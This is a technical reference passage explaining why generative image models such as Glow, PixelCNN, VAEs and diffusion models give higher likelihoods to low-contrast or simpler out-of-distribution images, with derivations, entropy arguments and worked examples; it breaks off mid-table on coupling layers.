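# How contrast changes and image corruptions shift model likelihoods and defeat density-based out-of-distribution detection

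## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. An image from the same source as the training images is in-distribution (ID), and an image from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier trained to tell dogs from trucks will also label a picture of a house number, sometimes with high confidence, so its operators would like a separate check that catches such pictures first. A density-based detector fits a generative model, a statistical model of what the training images look like, and rejects images with a low log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to an image. This method needs neither labels nor examples of OOD images, but the log-likelihood depends heavily on contrast, sharpness and noise. Lowering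 an image's contrast, blurring it or adding noise changes its score while the content stays the same, and an OOD image can score as well as an ID image, or better.

The idea of using density to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than the models in this report. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, worked on neural networks that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, and considered novel inputs an important source of error once such a network was in routine use. A network has little basis for its output in a region with few training examples, and the density of the training data measures how many there are.

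There is also a formal argument for the method, which Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) adopt from Bishop and extend in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Let p_ID(x) be the density of ID images at the image x, and p_OOD(x) the density of any other images that might appear. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, no detector catches more OOD images at a given false-alarm rate than one that ranks images by the ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x). We don't know p_OOD in advance, but if it is constant over the region where images can fall, the ratio is a constant divided by p_ID(x), and the best rule is to reject the images with the lowest p_ID(x).

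The argument depends on that "if". Most arrays of pixel values look like static, but the unfamiliar images that come from a camera or a dataset are concentrated in small parts of the space of possible arrays. Nothing in the argument rules out that p_ID is high in those parts too.

### Density and probability

A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, so the density at a single image is not the probability of that image, as *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out. A follow-up paper by the same group, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), illustrates how much this matters in spaces with thousands of dimensions. It uses a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has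 the highest density, but almost all samples lie about σ√d away from it, where σ is the standard deviation of each pixel value and d is the number of pixel values. For a small colour image with d = 3,072, that is about 55 standard deviations. The volume at that distance is so much larger than near the centre that it outweighs the lower density. The model therefore practically never produces the grey picture, even though the picture's log-density is higher than an ordinary sample's by d/2, or 1,536 in natural logarithms.

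The density also depends on the scale used for pixel values. Järve and colleagues show a pair of points whose order by density flips after a simple monotone transformation. The same can happen to images. Storing the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness itself spreads the dark tones apart and squeezes the bright ones together, so dark images lose density relative to bright ones, although the images and the probability of drawing them do not change.

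### How a generative model yields a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent code z = f(x), a vector with as many entries as the image has pixel values. The flow in most of the experiments on this subject is Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, built at OpenAI. Its log-likelihood is exact and has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

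Here p(z) is the density of the latent code under a simple fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The Jacobian matrix dz/dx contains the rate of change of every latent entry with respect to every pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant, |det(dz/dx)|, is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x, and the logarithm of this factor is the volume term.

The volume term is needed because f moves probability without creating or destroying any. Suppose f expands a tiny cube around x to twice its volume. The original cube must hold the same probability as the expanded one in half the space, so the density at x is 2p(z). An image can therefore have a high likelihood either because f maps it near the centre of the Gaussian or because f stretches space strongly around it.

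Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would be slow. Kingma and Dhariwal avoid this by composing f from many simple steps. The main one, the affine coupling layer, copies half its input unchanged and feeds that half to a small neural network, which outputs a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The Jacobian of this step is triangular, so the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. The volume terms of successive steps add up.

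Other kinds of generative model reach a likelihood by different routes:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which proposes latent codes for an image, with a decoder that turns codes back into images. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all codes, so Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, compute a lower bound on it.
- An autoregressive model predicts an image one value at a time. In the PixelCNN and PixelRNN networks of van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, each prediction is a set of probabilities for the 256 possible values, given all the values before it, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the values that actually occur.
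- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, derive from it a deterministic path that carries any image to Gaussian noise. The density at the end of the path, together with the volume change accumulated along it, gives the likelihood, much as in a flow.

### Whole-number pixels and bits per dimension

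Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while flows and most diffusion models describe continuous quantities. A model could therefore raise its log-likelihood without learning anything about pictures, by placing a spike of probability density of width w at every whole number. The height of the spikes grows as 1/w, so the log-likelihood rises without limit as w shrinks, even on test images.

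The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to every pixel value before the image enters the model. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain why this works in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Let Q(x) be the integral of the model's density over the unit cube that starts at the whole-number image x. Q(x) is then the probability the model assigns to the cube belonging to this one image. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-density of the noisy images cannot exceed the average of log Q(x), which is at most zero, so the model can no longer raise its average log-density without limit by placing spikes on whole-number pixel values. The dequantized log-likelihood is thus a lower bound on the log-probability of an exact array of pixel values, but it does not measure the probability that the image is familiar.

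Uniform noise makes the data harder to model, because a smooth network has to fit a density made up of flat-topped cubes. In *Flow++*, Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a second flow to choose the noise for each image. With uniform noise instead, their partly trained model was worse by about 0.127 bits per dimension.

Bits per dimension is the customary unit for all of this. It is the negative log-likelihood to base 2, divided by the number of pixel values D:

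bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Van den Oord and colleagues interpret it as the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. A model that treats all 256 values as equally likely scores 8.00. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a single multivariate Gaussian scores 4.70, van den Oord and colleagues' best network 3.00, Glow 3.35, and the diffusion model of Song and colleagues 2.99. A model in *Variational Autoencoding Discrete Diffusion with Enhanced Dimensional Correlations Modeling* (2025) reached 2.74. These comparisons slightly disfavour flows and other continuous models, because their figures include the gap between the dequantization bound and the true value, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains.

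Dividing by D makes large differences in density look small. For an image of 3,072 values, a shift of 0.01 bits per dimension changes the density by a factor of nearly two billion.

### From a likelihood to a decision

The oldest decision rule is a one-sided threshold: the detector labels an image OOD if log p(x) falls below some value τ and accepts it otherwise, however high its likelihood. Setting τ at the first percentile of log p(x) on held-out ID images, for example, gives a false-alarm rate of about one percent. Several groups, including Bishop's, used this rule in the mid-1990s.

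The Gaussian example suggests that an abnormally high density should also raise suspicion. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a two-sided rule in 2019, the typicality test. It takes a batch of m images and computes

ε̂ = | −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ) − H |

where the sum runs over the batch and H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p(x) that one expects from its own samples. In other words, ε̂ is the distance between the batch's average log-likelihood and the normal one, in either direction. Drawing samples from the model would be the textbook way to estimate H, but the group found that detection worked markedly better with the average over the training images.

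To set the threshold for ε̂ by bootstrap, one draws many batches of m images with replacement from held-out ID images, computes ε̂ for each, and takes the value that a chosen share of the batches fall below, 99 percent in the group's experiments. A new batch with a larger ε̂ counts as OOD. The test can be applied to a single image (m = 1) or to a group (m > 1), but group detection has to assume that the whole batch comes from one source. Because the test uses only the average log-likelihood, it misses a batch of entirely different images if their average happens to be normal or if somebody has edited the images to make it so.

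Most papers compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images correctly flagged against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability, given here in percent, that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more suspicious than a random ID image. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50.

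An AUROC below 50 means that the ranking is reversed. At an AUROC of 10, the detector scores the familiar image as more anomalous than the unfamiliar one in nine pairs out of ten. It still separates the two sources, and flipping its output would raise the AUROC to 90, but only someone who already knows what the OOD images look like can tell that it needs flipping.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

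Five collections of images recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels, hence 3,072 values per image.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers taken from street views, also 32 × 32.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters usually shrink to a small format.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, 28 × 28 pixels, hence 784 values.
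- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, also 28 × 28.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images and on SVHN. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the unfamiliar one. In both cases, they expected the unfamiliar images to receive lower likelihoods. Their version of Glow was small enough for one GPU but close to the original in quality, at 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with the original's 3.35.

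| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

*Average bits per dimension; a lower figure means a higher likelihood.*

The unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods than the familiar ones, by more than one bit per dimension in both cases, and higher even than the model's training images. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few outliers do not explain the averages. Over an image's 3,072 values, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits, so the typical house number has a density about 2^3300 times that of the typical CIFAR-10 photograph. By comparison, the 2025 model mentioned above improves on the best network of 2016 by 0.26 bits per dimension.

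A one-sided threshold fails here because any τ that accepts most CIFAR-10 photographs also accepts nearly all the house numbers, and the AUROC falls below 50. A threshold does easily reject images of random pixel values, though. The same Glow model assigns them 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice as many as a uniform distribution over pixel values would.

The group checked whether the result was an accident. It also held for RealNVP, an earlier flow. It appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Glow trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. Glow trained on ImageNet, a much broader collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to both SVHN and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for CIFAR-10.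 PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both of the original pairs, even though neither contains a volume term. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN case for Glow in the same year.

The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, as it should, and Glow trained on MNIST likewise assigns lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Rejecting images with high likelihoods therefore wouldn't fix the detector, because that rule would work for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN but fail for one trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, an explanation that can be tested by changing an image's contrast.

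Although Glow assigns house numbers a high density, Nalisnick and colleagues noted in 2019 that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like SVHN. In the Gaussian example, the grey picture's log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension higher than an ordinary sample's, yet the model practically never generates it. SVHN's lead of about one bit per dimension therefore doesn't mean that Glow is likely to generate such images. The density of a single image is not a measure of its familiarity.

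Later and better models have not removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested how well RealNVP flows of various sizes, trained on CelebA, detected CIFAR-10 images, and found no strong link between a flow's quality and its success as a detector. It also found that a diffusion transformer, a much more recent type of model, could fail catastrophically. Two 2026 papers that propose new detectors, Kim's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* and Bomatter, Geary and Gouk's *The Signal in the Noise*, still start from the premise that the plain likelihood is unreliable.

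*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. Lu, Hao and Chen reproduced the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result with Glow, then ranked only the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density. Plain, smooth images ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest for Glow, for the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT, and for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The rankings from PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model had a rank correlation of 0.89, although the two models differ in architecture, training objective and training data.

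## How changing contrast moves the likelihood

If SVHN scores higher than CIFAR-10 because its pixel values vary less, then lowering the contrast of any image should raise its likelihood. The edit moves every pixel value x towards or away from a mean m by the same factor:

x′ = m + k(x − m)

The contrast factor k scales each pixel's distance from the mean m. A pixel 60 levels brighter than the mean ends up 30 levels above it at k = 0.5 and 120 levels above it at k = 2. Setting k = 1 leaves the image unchanged, and k = 0 makes it uniform. The scaling multiplies the variance of the pixel values around m by k².

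Contrast changes move pixel values towards or away from either one fixed grey for all images, usually 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, or each image's own mean. Reducing contrast towards 128 makes dark images lighter and bright images darker, whereas changing contrast around an image's own mean keeps its overall brightness.

### Greying raises the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues greyed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards 128, then recomputed the log-likelihoods. The log-likelihoods rose for both datasets, so the effect does not depend on whether the images resemble the training data. A detector that rejects images with low likelihoods would be less likely to reject a photograph after its contrast was reduced.

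The extreme case of low contrast is a picture with the same value everywhere. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave a uniform picture of value 128 only 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test photographs. Glow trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black picture 0.339, compared with 2.958 for test images of clothes. No other input tested had a higher likelihood, so any one-sided threshold that accepts ordinary photographs also accepts blank pictures.

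### The latent and volume terms

Nalisnick and colleagues computed the latent term, log p(z), and the volume term of Glow's log-likelihood separately to find out which one favours SVHN. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by enough to make its total log-likelihood higher too.

That made the volume term the obvious possible cause. Training rewards a flow for a large determinant, and so for reacting strongly to small changes in the image, whereas many older training methods penalise this sensitivity. OpenAI's published code for Glow limits it by passing the scales in the coupling layers through a sigmoid function, which keeps them below 1, so these layers can only shrink volume. The group found that the reversal still occurs with this limit in place.

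For a cleaner test, the group built a constant-volume version, CV-Glow. Its coupling layers add the shift but leave out the scale, so they move points around without changing the volume between them. The only layers that still affect the volume are 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each pixel position with a learned matrix U. The volume term becomes

log |det(dz/dx)| = h · w · Σ log |det U|

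where h and w are the height and width of the image and the sum runs over the layers. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the image, so every image gets the same volume term. SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images. A reversal can therefore happen without any help from the volume term.

### The second-order analysis

CV-Glow is also simple enough for an approximate calculation of the gap. Let p be the model's density, p* the distribution of the training images and q the distribution of some other images. The other images score higher on average if

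E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] > 0

where E_q and E_p* are averages over the two sources. Nalisnick and colleagues approximate log p near a point x₀ by its slope and curvature there:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀)

The vector g is the gradient, and the matrix A contains the second derivatives. Averaging this over each source and subtracting removes the constant log p(x₀) and leaves

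E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p*) + ½ Tr[A(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where μ stands for a mean image, Σ for a covariance matrix around x₀, and Tr for the sum of the diagonal entries.

The next step assumes that the two sources have the same mean image and takes that image as x₀. The slope term then vanishes, leaving only the difference in covariance, weighted by the curvature. The assumption is rough. The group found that SVHN's averages at each pixel position lie within the range of CIFAR-10's, with a largest difference of just under 38 brightness levels. That difference is not negligible, because SVHN's values have a standard deviation of about 58 levels.

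In CV-Glow the volume term is constant and has no curvature, so A comes from the latent Gaussian alone. Its diagonal entries are −α_c²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and α_c depends only on the convolution weights for colour channel c. If the covariance matrices are diagonal, the difference becomes

−(1/2σ²) Σ α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c)

Here V_c is the variance of the pixel values in channel c, which range from 0 to 1, summed over all 1,024 positions.

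| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference | k at which SVHN's variance equals CIFAR-10's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 1.12 |
| Green | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 | 1.06 |
| Blue | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 155.9 | 189.2 | 33.3 | 1.10 |

*Summed pixel variances from Nalisnick and colleagues; the totals and the last column are this reference's own calculation.*

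With these figures, the predicted lead of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is

(1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

A square cannot be negative, so the predicted likelihood is higher for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned. This fits the earlier findings that the reversal appears throughout training and remains after averaging over five models. The sign is the same if a Laplace or logistic distribution replaces the latent Gaussian, because the logarithms of their densities also curve downwards. Swapping the two datasets flips the sign, as in the experiments. The group says SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets they compared, and a model trained on it does assign higher likelihoods to SVHN and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet itself.

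The approximation is crude, as the group acknowledges. It describes log p by its curvature at the average image, a blurry grey picture far from any real photograph. It also uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix and leaves out the derivatives of the networks that compute the shifts. It therefore omits correlations between neighbouring pixels, which make up most of what a flow learns about images.

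### How much contrast the variance account predicts

One way to check the analysis is to calculate how much extra contrast SVHN needs to score the same as CIFAR-10, which this reference does here itself. Raising the contrast by k multiplies SVHN's variance by k², so SVHN's predicted lead over CIFAR-10 disappears when k² × 155.9 = 189.2, which gives k = 1.10. The individual channels give values between 1.06 and 1.13, so the unknown weights α have little effect on the result.

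Stretching each image around its own mean requires a somewhat larger k, because part of SVHN's variance comes from differences in average brightness between images, which this stretch doesn't change. If those differences made up half of the total variance, k would have to be about 1.2.

The measured value is much larger than the variance account predicts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, found that SVHN's likelihoods coincide with CIFAR-10's at k = 2.0. If they stretched the images around a fixed grey and no values were cut off at black or white, SVHN's summed variance at that point would be about 624, more than three times CIFAR-10's. If they instead stretched each image around its own mean, the variance account would give k = 2.0 only if differences in brightness between images made up about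 93 percent of SVHN's variance. The account predicts the right direction, but something other than total variance determines the size of the effect.

### What a constant volume cannot explain

A second calculation, original to this reference, shows how large a likelihood gap CV-Glow could produce. The model's volume term is the same for every image, so log-likelihoods differ only in the latent term. For a standard Gaussian, that term is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, where ‖z‖ is the distance of the latent code z from the Gaussian's centre.

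Training also determines how far the codes lie from the centre. If the flow multiplied all its codes by a factor s, the volume term would gain D ln s, where D is the number of pixel values, and the latent term would change from −‖z‖²/2 to −s²‖z‖²/2. The sum is largest when the average of s²‖z‖² over the training images equals D. In a well-fitted flow, the average training image therefore scores D/2 nats (natural-log units) below the centre of the Gaussian, where the score is highest. An image can thus gain at most half a nat per dimension over the training average, or 0.72 bits, the same figure as for the grey picture in the Gaussian example.

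The gaps in ordinary Glow exceed this limit. SVHN's log-likelihood is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.997 higher than that of the training images. Uniform images score 2.8 to 2.9 bits per dimension higher than both sets. The same limit applies to ordinary Glow's latent term, so the volume term must account for at least 0.28 bits of SVHN's gap over the training images and at least 2 bits of the uniform images' gap. The volume term probably contributes more than this minimum for SVHN, since the histograms show a slightly lower latent term for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

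In the second-order approximation, the average CIFAR-10 image lies 0.72 bits per dimension below the centre, and this distance is proportional to the variance. SVHN's variance is 11 to 21 percent smaller than CIFAR-10's, depending on the channel, which gives it a lead of only 0.08 to 0.15 bits per dimension, far below the limit.

So a reversal can occur without the volume term, but one as large as Glow's requires it. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) criticise the second-order analysis for implicitly assuming that the latent and volume terms stay the same across datasets. Both vary considerably in their measurements. The volume term is constant for CV-Glow, so the criticism applies mainly to extending the conclusion to ordinary Glow.

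Osada and colleagues trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10, including Glow and CV-Glow, and tested them on two series of images that gradually changed in complexity, measured by compressed file size. One series was random noise averaged over larger and larger blocks. The other was CIFAR-10 photographs, made simpler by averaging or more complex by adding noise. In all ten combinations of flow and series, the codes moved towards the centre as the images became simpler. In the three flows whose volume term varies, that term also rose, so both terms of the log-likelihood were higher for simpler images.

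Their explanation is an inequality:

(ε²/L²)(1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

C(x) is the complexity of the image, P is the probability of a small ball of radius ε around its latent code, L is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near there, and C₁ is a constant. When the complexity falls, the right-hand side shrinks, so P or L must grow if the bound is tight. A larger P puts the code in a denser region, closer to the centre. A larger L allows a larger volume term, because the determinant cannot exceed L^D, but doesn't guarantee one. The general form of the inequality also rests partly on experimental observations, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation. They don't test contrast directly, although greying tends to make an image easier to compress because fewer brightness levels remain.

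The same work helps explain why SVHN's latent term is unremarkable. The codes of CIFAR-10 images lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre, as the theory of high-dimensional Gaussians predicts, and SVHN's codes lie at almost the same distance. Osada and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel. The images' unfamiliarity would push SVHN's codes farther out, and their simplicity pulls them back in. This remains a hypothesis because nobody can observe where the codes would lie if the images were equally unfamiliar but more complex.

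### The entropy identity

A more general account does not depend on the architecture of the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. For images from any source q,

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(x) over the source, and it is high when the images are spread over many possibilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the source. It is never negative and is zero only if the model describes the source perfectly. The identity follows from writing log p(x) as log q(x) − [log q(x) − log p(x)] and averaging.

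One would like the likelihood to measure only the divergence, that is, how badly the model fits the images in front of it. But the entropy enters as well, and it has nothing to do with the model. Applying the identity to both sources gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] = H(p*) − H(q) + KL(p*‖p) − KL(q‖p)

Even for a perfect model, where KL(p*‖p) = 0, the unfamiliar images have a higher average log-likelihood whenever their entropy is lower than that of the training images by more than KL(q‖p). Suppose SVHN's entropy were 5,000 bits per image below CIFAR-10's and its divergence from the model were 1,700 bits. Although the model fits SVHN badly, SVHN's average log-likelihood would then be 3,300 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10's, which is roughly the measured gap.

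The identity only concerns averages, but a detector has to judge single images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. If the score difference between a randomly drawn unfamiliar image and a randomly drawn familiar one has a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the unfamiliar image scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − s²/μ². When μ is three times s, for example, the ranking is wrong in at least eight out of nine pairs.

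### What contrast does to the entropy

Scaling the contrast by k multiplies all D pixel differences by k. This spreads the same probability over k^D times the volume, so the density falls by a factor of k^D and the entropy rises by D log₂ k bits, or log₂ k bits per dimension. If the divergence stays the same, doubling the contrast lowers the average log-likelihood of a source's images by exactly one bit per dimension, and halving it raises the average by one bit per dimension. These results hold only if no step clips or rounds the pixel values.

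The entropy grows by almost the same amount whether the edit scales contrast around a fixed grey or around each image's own mean. Scaling around the mean of each colour channel leaves three directions in the 3,072-dimensional space unchanged (the overall levels of red, green and blue), so the entropy grows by 3,069 log₂ k instead of 3,072 log₂ k.

This allows a third calculation, which is also this reference's own. SVHN's likelihood is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's. If the divergence stays the same, closing that gap requires log₂ k = 1.075, which gives a contrast factor k of about 2.1. The measured likelihoods match at k = 2.0, so this estimate is close, while the variance account's estimate of 1.1 was far off.

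The two accounts give different answers because they weight the directions of image space differently. Total variance is a sum over directions, and in photographs a few dominate it, such as overall brightness and large light and dark areas. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the spread in every direction, so the thousands of weak directions that describe fine detail count as much as the strong ones. Two datasets can therefore have similar total variances but very different entropies if one is smoother. Flows respond similarly because a coupling layer can apply large scales where it predicts pixels accurately from their neighbours.

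### Where the scaling rule breaks

High contrast pushes some pixel values out of range. With k = 2 and a fixed grey of 128, the software clips every value below 64 to black and every value above 191 to white. If SVHN's values followed a normal distribution around 128 with a standard deviation of 58 levels, about a quarter of them would be clipped. Fewer values are clipped if the edit uses each image's own mean instead of 128. Clipping merges values that used to differ, so the entropy rises by less than log₂ k.

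At very low contrast, rounding has a similar effect in the other direction. At k = 0.1, the 256 brightness levels are reduced to about 26, and at k = 0.005 only two or three are left. Storing the values without rounding would not help much, because dequantization adds uniform noise one level wide after the edit, and lowering the contrast does not shrink this noise. On a scale where one level has width 1, the noise has an entropy of 0 bits per dimension, and adding an independent signal cannot lower it. The entropy therefore stops falling as k shrinks, while log₂ k continues towards minus infinity.

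Reducing contrast to zero produces the uniform picture. With dequantization noise, its entropy is exactly 0, so all of its 0.589 bits per dimension, about 1,800 bits for the whole image, are divergence. According to the scaling rule, CIFAR-10 photographs would reach the same score at k = 0.14, when they still have about 35 brightness levels. Uniform pictures scored best of all the inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues tried, so the actual scores probably stop following the rule before k falls to 0.14.

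The assumption that the divergence stays the same is harder to justify, as a Gaussian example shows. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian and the images are samples from it, greyed by k = 0.1. Their entropy falls by 3.32 bits per dimension, but their divergence from the model rises from 0 to 2.61 bits. The average log-likelihood therefore increases by only 0.71 bits, just under the limit of 0.72. In a flow like Glow, the volume term can adapt to smooth images, so the divergence may rise less, but the identity does not determine by how much.

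Kim has some direct evidence that the divergence matters. Kim tested how well Glow models trained on various datasets detected images of pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Raising σ raises the contrast of the noise and adds the same entropy whatever the model's training data. Detection approached an AUROC of 100 in every case, but at a lower σ for the models trained on SVHN and CelebA than for those trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kim considers CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's, so entropy alone does not explain the difference.

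There is also reason to doubt that entropy alone explains the original reversal. If the model were perfect and no house number could ever occur among the training images, KL(q‖p) would be infinite and SVHN's likelihood would be zero. Since SVHN scores very well, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that imperfect fit is probably part of the story. They did not measure how much each term contributes, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem. The close agreement between 2.1 and 2.0 may be partly due to two errors cancelling, since at k = 2 some values saturate and the divergence almost certainly changes.

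### Variational autoencoders can behave differently

The entropy identity holds for any model with a density over images, but the divergence depends on the model and can be large enough to reverse the effect of contrast. In a variational autoencoder, the decoder outputs a probability distribution for each pixel's value, and the designer chooses the form of that distribution. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, U and colleagues, 2021) found that this choice determines whether high or low contrast gets a higher likelihood.

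A VAE decoder can model each pixel with the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which describes a value between 0 and 1 with a single parameter. This distribution can concentrate its density near black or white, but it cannot form a narrow peak at middle grey, where its density is about 1 even if the decoder reconstructs the pixel perfectly. Black and white pixels therefore score higher than grey ones regardless of reconstruction quality, and greying a high-contrast image moves its pixels toward the lowest-scoring values. When a VAE with this decoder was trained on CelebA, it assigned the highest likelihoods to faces that contrast strongly with a dark background and the lowest to faces with little contrast.

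The other option is a categorical distribution, which assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 values. In theory it introduces no bias, because it can place all its probability on any value. But Chauhan and colleagues found that their VAE reconstructed high-contrast images less accurately, so low-contrast images received higher likelihoods, as they do in flows. Nalisnick and colleagues also used a categorical decoder, which is consistent with their VAE giving SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

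Uniform pictures have no contrast, but their likelihood in these models still depends on their brightness. Chauhan and colleagues measured a U-shaped curve for both decoders, with high likelihoods for nearly black and nearly white pictures and lower ones for middle greys. The categorical decoder spreads its probability over several neighbouring values when the target is a middle grey, but concentrates it when the target is close to either end of the scale.

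## Why flows respond to local detail more than to content

The entropy identity predicts how far the average likelihood should move when contrast changes, but it doesn't explain how a flow computes that likelihood. Glow and similar flows transform images mostly through coupling layers. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that each of these layers predicts some pixels from others, often as accurately for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones.

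### A coupling layer as a predictor

A coupling layer transforms one half of its input, x_change, with a shift t and a log-scale s that its network computes from the copied half, x_id:

y = (x_change + t) · eˢ

Every s adds to the volume term, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies x_change + t, which pushes the latent code away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers its density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only if x_change + t is already close to zero, which means that −t accurately predicts x_change.

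A mask determines which pixels belong to which half. In RealNVP's checkerboard mask, the two halves alternate, so the network receives the direct neighbours of every pixel it has to predict. RealNVP and Glow also use channel-wise masks. For these, the flow first sorts the four pixels of each 2 × 2 block into separate channels, then predicts some channels from the others. Each channel is a coarser copy of the same picture, so the flow again predicts pixels from their neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs of both dogs and house numbers, so a network that has learned this from dogs can use it on house numbers.

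### One patch at two contrasts

For example, a 3 × 3 patch of grey values might have the rows 140, 156, 164; 124, 140, 140; and 116, 140, 140. The layer might predict the top, left, right and bottom pixels, each as the average of the two adjacent corners and the centre. Halving the contrast around 128 changes the rows to 134, 142, 146; 126, 134, 134; and 122, 134, 134.

| Pixel | Predicted and actual, k = 1 | Error | Predicted and actual, k = 0.5 | Error |
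|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 148, 156 | +8 | 138, 142 | +4 |
| Left | 132, 124 | −8 | 130, 126 | −4 |
| Right | 148, 140 | −8 | 138, 134 | −4 |
| Bottom | 132, 140 | +8 | 130, 134 | +4 |

The errors halve along with the contrast. Apart from a constant, a pixel with error e adds −½(e · eˢ)² + s to the log-likelihood, where eˢ is the scale. The effect of the smaller errors depends on whether the scale adapts to them:

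| Contrast and scale | Scaled error | Latent term | Volume term | Total per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, scale 1/8 | ±1 | −0.50 | −2.08 | −2.58 |
| k = 0.5, scale 1/8 | ±0.5 | −0.13 | −2.08 | −2.20 |
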